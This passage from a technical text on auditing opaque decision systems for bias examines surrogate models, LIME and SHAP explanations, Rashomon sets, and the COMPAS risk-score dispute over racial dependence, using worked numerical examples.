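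Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether surrogates of this kind mislead people who know the field. Of the 47 law students they recruited, 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and the rest reported at least some familiarity. The data covered about 32,000 defendants released on bail in US state courts between 1990 and 2009, with 37 inputs for each defendant. The students first marked which inputs a system should and should not use. Race and gender topped the list of inputs to exclude, while previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court topped the list of inputs to use.

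The researchers then built a system that used race and gender and ignored the two inputs the students wanted. It was a readable set of rules, so they could show it directly to some of the 41 students as a baseline. Each of the others saw one of three surrogates, which differed in the inputs they named. All the students were also given the fidelity of what they saw, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

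| What the student saw | Fidelity | Race and gender named | Would trust the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system itself | 100% | Yes | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and both wanted inputs | 98.9% | Yes | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of those four inputs | 97.3% | No | 70% |
| Surrogate with both wanted inputs only | 98.2% | No | 88% |

The students were all judging the same system. Fidelity could not have served as a warning, because the surrogate that 10% trusted and the one that 88% trusted differed in fidelity by only 0.7 percentage points, or about 56 of the roughly 8,000 defendants in the test data. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but this evidently did little good. In their written reasons, students mostly referred to whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

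The remaining six students took part in a small follow-up. They could question the explanation, for example by asking how the system treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

The percentages imply only about ten people in each group. If seven out of ten trust a system, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 35% to 93%. The difference between explanations that named race and those that did not is too large to be chance, but the difference between 70% and 88% may be due to one or two people. For the follow-up, the interval runs from below 1% to 64%, so the idea is promising but has almost no evidence behind it. The students had also just marked race and gender as forbidden, which may have made them look for those two words. A professional auditor would have more time and more information than one page of rules.

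Larger studies of ordinary people have found similar results. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 600 people to decide whether short biographies described professors or teachers, with advice from an AI model. They trained one model on words about the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and another on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "dance", then chose 14 biographies on which both models gave the same advice. Participants who saw highlighted job words rated the model's fairness at 3.53 out of 5, while those who saw highlighted gendered words rated theirs at 2.54.

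Both sets of highlights were accurate, unlike the misleading surrogates in the bail study. But the advice was identical, including its mistakes about women and men, so the ratings depended on the highlighted words and not on how the model treated anyone. People who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of the advice, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%, but the first group was no better at identifying which advice was wrong.

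Bias is harder to notice when a model uses a proxy for gender than when it uses gender itself. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 people predicted whether borrowers would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. For some participants the model used gender, and for others it used the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Showing how much each input contributed lowered the fairness rating by 0.89 points when gender was an input, but made no significant difference when the bias came through the university. One participant suspected that a college was for women only but couldn't tell from the charts what to make of it.

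The researchers then told people that the model approved 60% of men and 40% of women, and showed some of them how strongly each university was associated with women. Among people who had seen the proxy explanations, both pieces of information together lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 points and raised the share of women they approved by about 10 percentage points. But recognising the bias did not reliably lead to better decisions. Explanations alone had reduced approvals of women, and people who got the explanations and both pieces of information made no fairer decisions than people who got none of these.

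An audit report can at least state each input's association with the protected groups and the disparity itself, information these participants lacked. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a display of a model's ethnic bias on 48 non-experts making parole decisions. With the display, the non-experts made less biased decisions than they did alone, but only marginally less biased ones than with the model's advice and no display. The bias figures were randomly generated, so the experiment measured how people respond to such a display, not whether it helps them correct a real model.

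### When correlation scrambles the ranking

Auditors often summarise a model as a ranked list of its most important inputs. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested how accurate such lists remain when inputs are correlated. They generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, one with independent inputs and the other with correlated ones. The correlations were mostly mild, with a median size of about 0.20. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, so they knew the true order of importance.

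On each dataset they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network. They ranked the inputs with LIME, SHAP, partial dependence (how the average output changes as one input varies) and permutation importance (how much accuracy falls after shuffling one input's values). They repeated everything 500 times and measured how closely the rankings agreed with the true order for the top ten inputs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

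With independent inputs, agreement was close to 1 for every method. With correlated inputs, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, one of the three strongest inputs dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no weight rose to the top. These errors are much more serious than swaps between inputs of nearly equal weight, which would also lower agreement but do little harm.

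These methods assume that inputs vary independently. To isolate the effect of loan size, for example, a method may combine a large loan with the monthly repayment of a small one and run the model on the result. No real applicant has that combination, so the model was not trained on such cases.

The experiment doesn't show how often a surrogate misdescribes a black box, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what each trained model had learned. A random forest might have learned to rely on a correlated stand-in. A ranking that put the stand-in near the top would then describe the forest accurately, even though it didn't match the weights that generated the data.

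*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from an explanation of a model. In its simulations, too, correlated inputs made the explanations worse. But the explanations agreed poorly with the true effects even when the inputs were independent, whereas Cickovic and Serafino found almost perfect agreement. One likely reason is that Ragodos and colleagues also checked whether each effect had the right sign. SHAP measures the effect of a person's value being above or below average, so even if increasing an input always raises the score, that input gets a negative number for anyone below the average.

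Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting correlated inputs into clusters, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting the importance of each cluster. The example with two identical inputs shows why this can work, since the total is the same however the software divides the weight between x₁ and x₂. An auditor of the lender could report one figure for postcode, branch and home ownership together. The protected attribute should stay outside the clusters, or the total will hide what the client asked about. Cickovic and Serafino admit that with dozens of overlapping inputs, deciding which belong together is a research task in itself.

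### Many surrogates, one fidelity

Researchers call the existence of many equally accurate models that work in different ways the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose error is within a chosen percentage of the lowest error anyone has found. If the best surrogate has an R squared of 0.95 and the auditor allows 10% more error, the set includes every surrogate with an R squared of at least 0.945. (For a perfect surrogate the lowest error is zero, and so is 10% of it, so a fixed margin in R squared is more practical.)

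The members of this set can give opposite impressions of the role of race or sex, as Chang and colleagues' two models of the Florida defendants did. For linear surrogates, the auditor can calculate how far the group's coefficient could move without a noticeable loss of fidelity. Let s be 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else, and let R²ₛ measure how well a linear model predicts s from the other inputs. If the auditor moves the group's coefficient by δ from its best value and refits the rest, then

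$$\text{loss in }R^2=\frac{\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s)\,(1-R_s^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

When the coefficient on s changes, the other coefficients adjust to offset the change as far as they can, so only the part of s that the other inputs cannot predict adds to the error. The better those inputs predict group membership, the further the coefficient on s can move for the same increase in error.

Suppose the lender's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the groups are equal in size, and the auditor accepts a loss of 0.005 in R squared:

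| How well other inputs predict group (R squared) | Group coefficient can move by | Gap between groups in that surrogate moves by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 0.36 | 3.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.90 | 8.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.99 | 28.3 points | 0.3 points |

When the other inputs predict group membership almost perfectly, the surrogate's coefficient on group membership can take almost any value, but the gap between the groups' average scores barely changes. The auditor can therefore still measure the disparity, but cannot tell from the coefficients which input causes it.

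Suppose the best surrogate gives membership of group B a coefficient of −6 points. By the same figures, if the other inputs predict group with an R squared of 0.36, the coefficient can lie anywhere from −9.5 to −2.5, so every linear surrogate in the set shows a penalty. At an R squared of 0.90, the range is −14.9 to 2.9, and an auditor can't tell from the file whether group B loses or gains points once the other inputs are taken into account. Sampling error widens both ranges.

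The formula covers only one form of surrogate, and the choice of form can reverse the conclusion by itself. Suppose half of group A has low income and half has high income, while everyone in group B has middle income. The system gives 1 point for high income and nothing otherwise. Now code income as 0, 1 or 2 and consider a linear surrogate that gives 0.5 points per income level and subtracts 0.5 from members of B:

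| Applicant | System | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, low income | 0 | 0 |
| Group A, high income | 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Group B, middle income | 0 | 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

Its fidelity is perfect, yet it shows a penalty for group B that the system does not contain. A surrogate with a separate value for each income level and no term for group also has perfect fidelity, and it shows no penalty. A similar question comes up in the dispute about COMPAS, where a linear model may have mistaken a curved effect of age for an effect of race. In the income example, group and income level have a linear correlation of zero, although an applicant's income level determines their group. The auditor should therefore use a flexible model, not just a linear one, to test whether the other inputs predict the protected attribute.

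An auditor can't list every possible surrogate but can fit a varied collection. A reasonable collection would include linear models, additive models and short trees, each fitted with and without the protected attribute, with and without its strongest correlates, and on several random subsets of the data. The auditor sets the acceptable loss of fidelity beforehand, discards surrogates that lose more, and reports the lowest and highest value of each finding among the rest. Ranges for the group's coefficient should cover only surrogates that adjust for the same inputs. Otherwise they would mix answers to different questions, like the −0.6 and the 0 in the postcode example.

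*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that proposed measuring how much apparent fairness varies among surrogates of similar fidelity. Otherwise, someone with an interest in the outcome could present only the surrogate that makes the system look fairest. In the bail study, an auditor who accepted any fidelity above 97% would have kept all three surrogates, one of which included race and gender. That would not have proved that the system used either, but it would have been reason enough not to rule that out.

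Ragodos and colleagues had some success averaging explanations over several accurate models, but combining SHAP and LIME on a single model did not help. An average is useful for estimating an effect but risky in a discrimination audit. If five surrogates show a penalty of 10 points and five show none, the average is 5, which matches none of them. With the full range from 0 to 10, the client can see that the data are not enough to settle whether there is a penalty, and that the auditor needs cases in which the correlated inputs differ.

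## A worked dispute: what surrogates showed about the COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a commercial score that courts and jails in the United States use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), has kept the formula secret. Several outside groups have fitted surrogates to the same scores from Broward County, Florida, and disagreed about whether the scores depend on race.

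They all started from the file ProPublica obtained. It covers 18,610 people whom the county scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. Reporters matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75% of a sample of 400. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The file gives each person's age, sex, race and criminal history, but not the answers defendants gave about work, school and drugs.

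### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes a logistic regression on 6,172 of these defendants. It is a linear surrogate for the log-odds that COMPAS rates someone medium or high risk instead of low. The main coefficients were:

| Input | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Under 25, compared with 25 to 45 | 1.308 |
| Over 45, compared with 25 to 45 | −1.356 |
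| Reoffended within two years | 0.686 |
| Black, compared with white | 0.477 |
| Misdemeanour charge, compared with felony | −0.311 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 |
| Female | 0.221 |

The race coefficient has a standard error of 0.069, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Being Black multiplies the odds of a higher rating by 1.61 in the model. ProPublica reported this as Black defendants being 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

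The 45% figure is correct only for one kind of defendant. The regression predicts a 17.9% chance of a higher rating for a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. For an otherwise identical Black man, the chance is 25.9%, which is 45% higher. If both men have five prior offences, the chances are 45.5% and 57.4%, and the second is only 26% higher than the first.

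In its main article, ProPublica wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, reoffending, age and gender. The regression supports only the narrower claim that scores differed by race among defendants who were alike on the inputs in the table. One of those inputs is whether the person reoffended in the following two years, which nobody could have known when the county calculated the score. Including it makes sense for comparing people who later behaved alike, but a model with this input can't describe how COMPAS works.

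ProPublica also compared error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. These rates were calculated directly from recorded scores and outcomes, so they do not depend on the regression.

The argument is about what the error rates mean. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) object that a difference in average scores is not the same as a biased test. They point out that Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates. Among those rated high risk, for example, 75% of Black defendants and 73% of white defendants reoffended. This comparison tests whether a rating predicts equally well for both groups, not whether race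 affects the ratings of two people with the same record, which ProPublica tried to find out with its regression.

### How three age bands could create a race effect

The most detailed criticism of the regression came from Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They argue that ProPublica misrepresented how COMPAS uses age. The regression puts everyone aged 25 to 45 in one band, as if COMPAS treated a man of 26 and a man of 44 alike. If the score falls steadily with age and Black defendants are younger within the band, their higher scores can appear in the regression as an effect of race.

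Black defendants in Broward County had a median age of 27 when scored, compared with 33 for white defendants. Rudin and colleagues estimate that COMPAS scores a 27-year-old 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old with the same answers, on the raw scale from which the company derives the 1 to 10 score. ProPublica's regression treats the two as the same age because both fall in its middle age band.

This shows how a false alarm could arise, but not that one did. One way to check is to replace the three age bands with a curve and see whether the race coefficient remains. Rudin and colleagues rebuilt the criminal histories from the raw records and repeated the regression on 5,759 defendants, but they kept the three bands. Their race coefficient was 0.521, slightly larger than ProPublica's. They didn't report a race coefficient from a regression with a better age curve, and tested for an effect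 of race in a different way.

(The study's 2018 preprint, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, described ProPublica's age term as a straight line. The published version corrects this to three bands.)

### Reading the age curve from the lowest scores

Rudin and colleagues decided against fitting a flexible surrogate to the scores and reading off its curve for age. The file lacks most of the questionnaire, so the curve would include the effect of any missing answers that vary with age. Suppose that answers about employment add 0.6 points on average at age 20 and 0.2 at age 40. A surrogate without those answers will overstate the effect of age over those 20 years by 0.4 points.

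They used the lowest scores at each age instead. The company's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violent-crime version of the score, in which age and age at first arrest lower the score and everything else raises it. Written with curves in place of fixed weights, the raw score is

$$f = a(\text{age}) + b(\text{age at first arrest}) + \text{terms that are never negative}$$

The lowest possible score at a given age should belong to someone who has just had their first arrest and gets zero on everything else. For that person, age and age at first arrest are equal. If the data contain at least one such person aged t, then

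$$\min_{\text{people aged } t} f = a(t)+b(t)$$

The missing answers drop out, no matter how strongly their average varies with age. If the printed formula were exact, a plot of scores against age would have a straight lower edge.

The edge fell less steeply at older ages. For the general score, it fell by 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.033 from 33 to 50 and by 0.021 after that. For the violent-crime score, it fell by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22 and by 0.026 from about 48.

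Each curve is based on about 100 people. Rudin and colleagues removed fewer than ten others for each score because they were well below the edge, probably due to a wrong age. They also checked that the bend was not due to having more young people in the data, since a larger group usually has a lower minimum. When they sampled at most 150 people of each age, the curve hardly changed.

The main risk is that nobody of a certain age gave the least risky answers. The questionnaire asks about finishing school and about work over the past year, and few 18-year-olds may have low-risk answers to both. The edge would then be too high at young ages, and part of the bend would come from schooling and work rather than age. Rudin and colleagues think this unlikely because several people of the same age often had the same lowest score. That is good evidence, but people who all gave the least risky answers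 available at their age would also have identical scores.

Northpointe's reply made it more credible that COMPAS depends nonlinearly on age. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, the rejoinder by Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), quotes Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe, who wrote that the guide gives "a clearly informal description" and that discussing transformations of the inputs was beyond its scope. Jackson and Mendoza did not say that COMPAS transforms age, but they would have had little reason to mention transformations if the formula printed in the guide were exact.

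The same method worked less well for criminal history. After subtracting the age curve from each score, Rudin and colleagues found that past charges explained little of the remainder, and concluded that COMPAS seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history. The company replied that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. When the researchers counted arrests instead, a clearer lower edge appeared, and they now thought cleaner data might reveal the dependence. An auditor can therefore miss an important input because the data count something slightly different from what the system counts.

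### Does race help to predict the remainder?

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the general score, then trained four types of model to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, first without race and then with it. To check the age curve, they also compared models with and without age. The table gives each model's typical error in raw-score points. Boosting, like a random forest, combines many decision trees, and a support vector machine is another flexible method.

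| Model | Without race | With race | Without age | With age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.565 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.528 | 0.525 |
| Boosting | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.513 | 0.507 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.523 | 0.518 |

Adding race reduced the error by only 2% to 3%. (The preprint gives 0.572 and 0.520 for the linear and boosting models without race, which makes no practical difference.) Every model that used race had a counterpart without it that was almost as accurate. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are taken into account.

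Because the inputs are correlated, an accurate surrogate can't prove whether COMPAS depends on race. The figures in the table are also less reassuring than they look. In all four models, adding race reduced the error two to four times as much as adding age did. The improvement from adding age is a baseline because, by Rudin and colleagues' own account, there was nothing left to find when age was added.

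The errors can also be turned into an approximate gap in scores. For the linear model, adding race lowers the average squared error from 0.573² to 0.562², a drop of 0.0125. About half of the defendants are Black, so the variance of a yes-or-no column for being Black is 0.25. If the whole improvement comes from a difference between Black defendants and everyone else, and race is unrelated to the other inputs, the size of that difference is

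$$\sqrt{\frac{0.573^2-0.562^2}{0.25}}\approx 0.22$$

Up to age 33, the age curve falls by 0.056 points a year, so being four years younger would raise a defendant's score by 0.22 points. A court might well care about a gap of that size between people of the same age with the same record. The first assumption may make the estimate too large, because some of the improvement could come from differences among the other racial groups. The second makes it too small, because race is related to age and criminal history. The boosting model gives a similar estimate of 0.25.

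Correlated inputs also weaken the test. Jackson and Mendoza objected that the models "without age" still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age and could have stood in for it. The same objection applies to race, which is related to age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues did not report how well age and criminal history predict race.

### The missing answers

The missing questionnaire answers are a bigger problem for the conclusion about race. Rudin and colleagues list how much of each part of the questionnaire they could reconstruct:

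| Part of the questionnaire | Items available | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent |
| Vocation and education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |

The available data covered 4 of the 26 items in the general score. The missing 22 include whether the defendant has a job, their usual grades at school, and how hard it is to find work above the minimum wage. If COMPAS disadvantages Black defendants through a proxy, these items are obvious candidates.

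Rudin and colleagues tried to deal with this by using race as a stand-in for the answers about work, school and drugs. They reasoned that these answers are highly correlated with race, so if the answers mattered much, adding race to the models should have helped. But race can be a poor guide to any one person's answers, even if the answers differ between groups.

Suppose the remainder is just a 1-point penalty for poor answers about work, which 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants receive. The groups are the same size, and nothing else in the file predicts who gets the penalty. A model without race predicts 0.5 for everyone, with a typical error of 0.500. A model with race predicts 0.6 for Black defendants and 0.4 for white defendants, with a typical error of 0.490. This improvement is about the same as in the real data, yet the remainder in this example depends only on a proxy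 for race, the answers about work, which give Black defendants an average penalty 0.2 points higher.

The example doesn't show that COMPAS works this way. The real remainder might come mostly from answers that don't differ between racial groups, or from mistakes in the records. But an auditor would see the same small improvement from adding race either way.

### A readable surrogate that fitted badly

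Tan and colleagues had already encountered the problem of missing answers when they applied Distill-and-Compare, which compares a surrogate with a model of real outcomes, to the same data. No type of surrogate reproduced the 1 to 10 score well. The typical error was 2.11 points for a linear model, 2.01 for an additive model, 2.00 for an additive model with pairs of inputs and 2.02 for a random forest. If scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, an error of 2 points would correspond to an R squared of only about 0.5.

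When a random forest does no better than a readable model, the readable model's form is probably not what limits the fit. The number of cases wasn't the main limit either. Tan and colleagues found about 3,000 more people who had scores but no recorded outcomes, and adding them lowered the error only from 2.00 to 1.98. Training on just 1,000 people raised the error to 2.1.

The auditors' test for missing inputs, which looks for people on whom the surrogate and the outcome model both make large errors, was also positive. The correlation between the two models' errors was small, between 0.10 and 0.13, but the interval excludes zero, and the auditors know from the company's own documents that inputs are missing.

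The surrogate leaves half of the variation unexplained, so its curves need careful reading. Its curve for number of prior offences agreed with the outcome model's over most of the range. For race, however, the surrogate gave African Americans a higher risk, and white defendants a lower risk, than the outcomes supported. This is a second sign of a racial gap, and ProPublica's age bands can't explain it because this surrogate allows age to follow a curve. But missing answers that differ between racial groups could produce the gap.

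The curve for age shows how much missing answers might mislead. Tan and colleagues' surrogate gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, although the outcome model gave the youngest the highest risk. They suggested that COMPAS might handle interactions badly at that age. The lower edge that Rudin and colleagues found is also highest for the youngest defendants. Both results could be correct if very young people tend to give less risky answers to the missing questions, for instance because they have had less time to need treatment for addiction. The surrogate's curve would then include the average effect of those answers, while the lower edge would leave it out. Only about 3% of the people in the file were between 18 and 20, so chance could also have contributed.

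The surrogates agree better about sex. Tan and colleagues' surrogate gave women a higher risk than their outcomes supported, and in ProPublica's regression women were 19% more likely than comparable men to get a higher score. When Rudin and colleagues repeated that regression, the coefficient for sex fell from 0.221 to 0.124 and was no longer clearly different from zero. A direct count supports the first two results, though. ProPublica found that 47.5% of the women COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men it rated high risk. Northpointe sells a version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

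### How much could a well-fitting model depend on race?

ProPublica presented a surrogate that used race, and Rudin and colleagues presented others that approximated COMPAS almost as well without it. These examples don't show which levels of dependence on race the data rule out. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) considered all the models that approximate COMPAS with low error and looked for those that depend on race the most and the least.

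An auditor can apply this idea to a Rashomon set, which is the set of models in a chosen family whose error is low enough to accept. This requires a measure of how much a model depends on race, such as permutation importance, the rise in error after shuffling the race column. The auditor then searches the set for the models with the lowest and highest values. Every well-fitting model in the family uses race if the lowest value is well above zero, and none uses it much if the highest is close to zero.

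For linear surrogates of the remainder, the errors in Rudin and colleagues' table are enough for a rough version, with the same two assumptions as before. The squared error rises with the square of the distance from the best race coefficient, so the acceptable coefficients extend equally far on either side of 0.22:

| Largest typical error accepted | Extra points for being Black | Equivalent in years of age |
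|---|---|---|
| 0.562 (the best model) | 0.22 | 4 |
| 0.565 (the best model without age) | 0.11 to 0.34 | 2 to 6 |
| 0.573 (the best model without race) | 0 to 0.45 | 0 to 8 |

An auditor who accepts the model without race as accurate enough must also accept one in which race counts for twice as much as in the best model. Shuffling race would not change the squared error of the model without race but would raise that of the other by about 15%. With a stricter error limit of 0.565, the error Rudin and colleagues treated as no real change when they tested age, every acceptable linear surrogate shows a penalty for Black defendants. Whether race appears to matter therefore depends on the error limit the auditor chooses.

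This range covers only models built from the inputs in the file. COMPAS uses answers that are not in the file, so it isn't one of those models, and its dependence on race or proxies for race could lie outside the range. An auditor with all 26 items might find that the penalty disappears once the surrogate includes the answers about work and school. That would show where the gap comes from, but someone would still have to decide whether a court should hold those answers against a defendant.

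### What only disclosure could settle

The company, equivant, states in *Risk/Needs Assessments* that race is not part of any calculation of the score. None of the surrogates contradicts this, since a racial gap can arise through other inputs, but they can't confirm it either.

The number of inputs COMPAS uses is disputed. In *The Age of Secrecy*, Rudin and colleagues wrote that it uses up to 137 questionnaire variables. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, had already rejected that number in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a January 2018 reply to an article by other researchers. It said that the risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items assess what help a defendant needs. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violent-crime score depends on at most 26 of the 137.

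The counts of six and 26 inputs could both be right if equivant counts a whole group of questions as one input. But the printed formula for the violent-crime score has five terms, and equivant did not name the six inputs. The difference matters to an auditor because one input called "vocation and education" can contain 12 questions, any of which might be a proxy for race.

Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its inputs and scoring. Defendants don't have this access. Rudin and colleagues cite Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but couldn't show that it had changed his score. A surrogate that was typically off by 2 points on a 10-point scale would not have helped him much, but anyone with the formula could have calculated the correct score in minutes.

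Surrogates can at least flag cases that need checking. Rudin and colleagues found people with long records and very low scores for violent crime, including one with 22 earlier arrests and the lowest possible score. They argue that missing answers can only raise a score, so these scores should be impossible unless someone entered the wrong data. Their conclusion is too strong, because age alone lowers the violent-crime score by about 2 points between 20 and 60, and an older person could have a long record and a low score if the record carries little weight. An auditor would need the formula and the person's form to tell which explanation is right.

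An auditor would need both the formula and the defendants' answers to measure the racial gap and trace it to particular questions. The formula gives the weight of each question but not how the answers differ between Black and white defendants in Broward County. With both, the auditor could calculate each question's contribution to the gap without a surrogate. Rudin and colleagues reported in their rejoinder that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which they welcomed as a big change.

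Even full disclosure would not show what happens after the county calculates the score. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a comment on the study, Alexandra Chouldechova points out that judges use scores like COMPAS to inform their decisions, but the scores do not determine them. No formula sets how much weight a judge gives the score. An auditor who wants to know whether Black defendants spend longer in jail because of COMPAS therefore also needs records of what judges decided.

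## Using explanations of single decisions as audit evidence

Glenn Rodríguez could not show that a mistake on his form had changed his COMPAS score. Someone in his position needs an account of one decision, which local surrogates offer. A few dozen of these accounts are not a finding about the whole system, because each one describes only a small neighbourhood of cases, and the auditor decides how large that neighbourhood is.

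### How LIME explains one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain why the lender's system refused an applicant x, an auditor would:

1. generate a few thousand variations of x by changing some of the inputs;
2. submit each variation z to the system and record the output f(z);
3. give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from x;
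4. fit a small linear model to the weighted outputs and read its coefficients as the explanation.

The fitted model is

$$g_x=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here D is the distance between a variation and the applicant, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Ω keeps the model short, usually by limiting the number of inputs it can use.

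An auditor with only a fixed file can't run LIME on the system, because step 2 needs many new queries. Ribeiro and colleagues timed their method with 5,000 variations per explanation, and at that rate explaining 100 decisions would take 500,000 queries. LIME also gives coefficients only to features the auditor can vary. If the system never receives ethnicity, ethnicity won't appear in any explanation, even when the explanation includes a postcode that strongly predicts it.

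### How the width changes the answer

Suppose the vendor's system receives each applicant's sex and sorts income into four bands. It deducts 10 points from women in the lowest band and adds 10 points for women in the other three. The auditor wants to explain why the system refused a woman in the lowest band. The variations cover both sexes and all four bands equally, and each band counts as one unit of distance.

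Sex and income vary independently here, so the coefficient for being a woman is the weighted average of the system's adjustment for women in each band. A band u steps away gets the weight exp(−u²/σ²). With a width of 1, the three higher bands have weights of 0.368, 0.018 and 0.0001, or 0.386 together, and the coefficient is

$$\frac{-10\times 1+10\times 0.386}{1+0.386}=-4.4$$

Other widths give other answers:

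| Width σ | Coefficient for being a woman |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −9.6 points |
| 1 | −4.4 points |
| 2 | +1.1 points |
| 5 | +4.3 points |
| Unlimited | +5.0 points |

This applicant would have scored 10 points more if she had been a man. Only the surrogate model fitted to the narrowest neighbourhood around her case comes close to showing this, and those fitted to wide neighbourhoods suggest that her sex helped her. Each model's coefficient for sex is a correct average for its own neighbourhood, as in the experiment by Poyiadzi and colleagues, where a coefficient changed sign as the circular neighbourhood shrank.

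Most users keep the software's default width. In the Python package, this is 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, according to the chapter *LIME* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook. Molnar finds no good reason for the 0.75. The R version uses the square root itself, according to *LIME and Neighborhood*, another online chapter. For two inputs, the widths are 1.06 in Python and 1.41 in R, which give coefficients of −3.9 and −1.4 in the formula above. An auditor could therefore cut the apparent penalty by nearly two thirds by switching from Python to R.

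Choosing a very narrow neighbourhood doesn't solve the problem. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest's classification of a wine. At a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero, and increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the inputs. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME, shows that an unlucky width can give a coefficient of zero to an input that matters. In his textbook, Molnar advises trying several widths and admits that he has no better advice. An auditor who tries several should publish the full table of results, as for any set of surrogates that fit about equally well.

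SHAP has no width to set. It starts from the average output, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time while filling in the rest with other people's values, and averages each input's effect over every order. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) points out that the popular shortcut for computing SHAP also fits a weighted linear model. Its weights are chosen to reproduce that average, not to favour nearby cases. Suppose half of the applicants are women and the income bands are equal in size. For the woman in the example, revealing sex first adds 2.5 points and revealing it second takes away 5, so SHAP attributes the average, −1.25 points, to her sex and the rest of the penalty to her income.

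### Variations that resemble nobody

LIME's standard version for tables splits each numerical input into four bins with equal numbers of people. To make each variation, it picks a random bin for each input, then a random value inside that bin. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* notes that it does this separately for each input, so the variations don't preserve correlations in the real data. Suppose every applicant is in the same quarter for loan size as for monthly repayment. Then only one variation in four has a combination of bins found in the real data. If a third input always matches the other two in the same way, only one in 16 does.

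The coefficients therefore depend partly on how the system scores people who could never apply. They can reflect a penalty that harms nobody because it applies only to impossible combinations of attributes, or they can hide a penalty that real applicants face. A system could also respond to these invented applicants differently from real ones, in which case the explanations would misdescribe how it treats real people.

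The variations and their weights depend only on which bins the applicant falls into, so two applicants who share every bin get the same explanation, apart from random noise. This happens even if one scored 61 and was approved while the other scored 59 and was refused.

SHAP also runs the system on invented combinations of inputs. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function of two inputs in which the first had a SHAP value of zero for every case that could occur, although the output clearly depended on it. The function's values for impossible cases cancelled the effect. Ranking inputs by their average SHAP values over the whole population, as is common, would put this one last. They instead shuffle each column of the data separately and calculate SHAP values for the shuffled rows, and they prove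 that an input whose average is zero across all those combinations is irrelevant. An auditor using SHAP to argue that a system ignores sex should take this step, which costs almost nothing if queries are free.

### Why explanations don't add up

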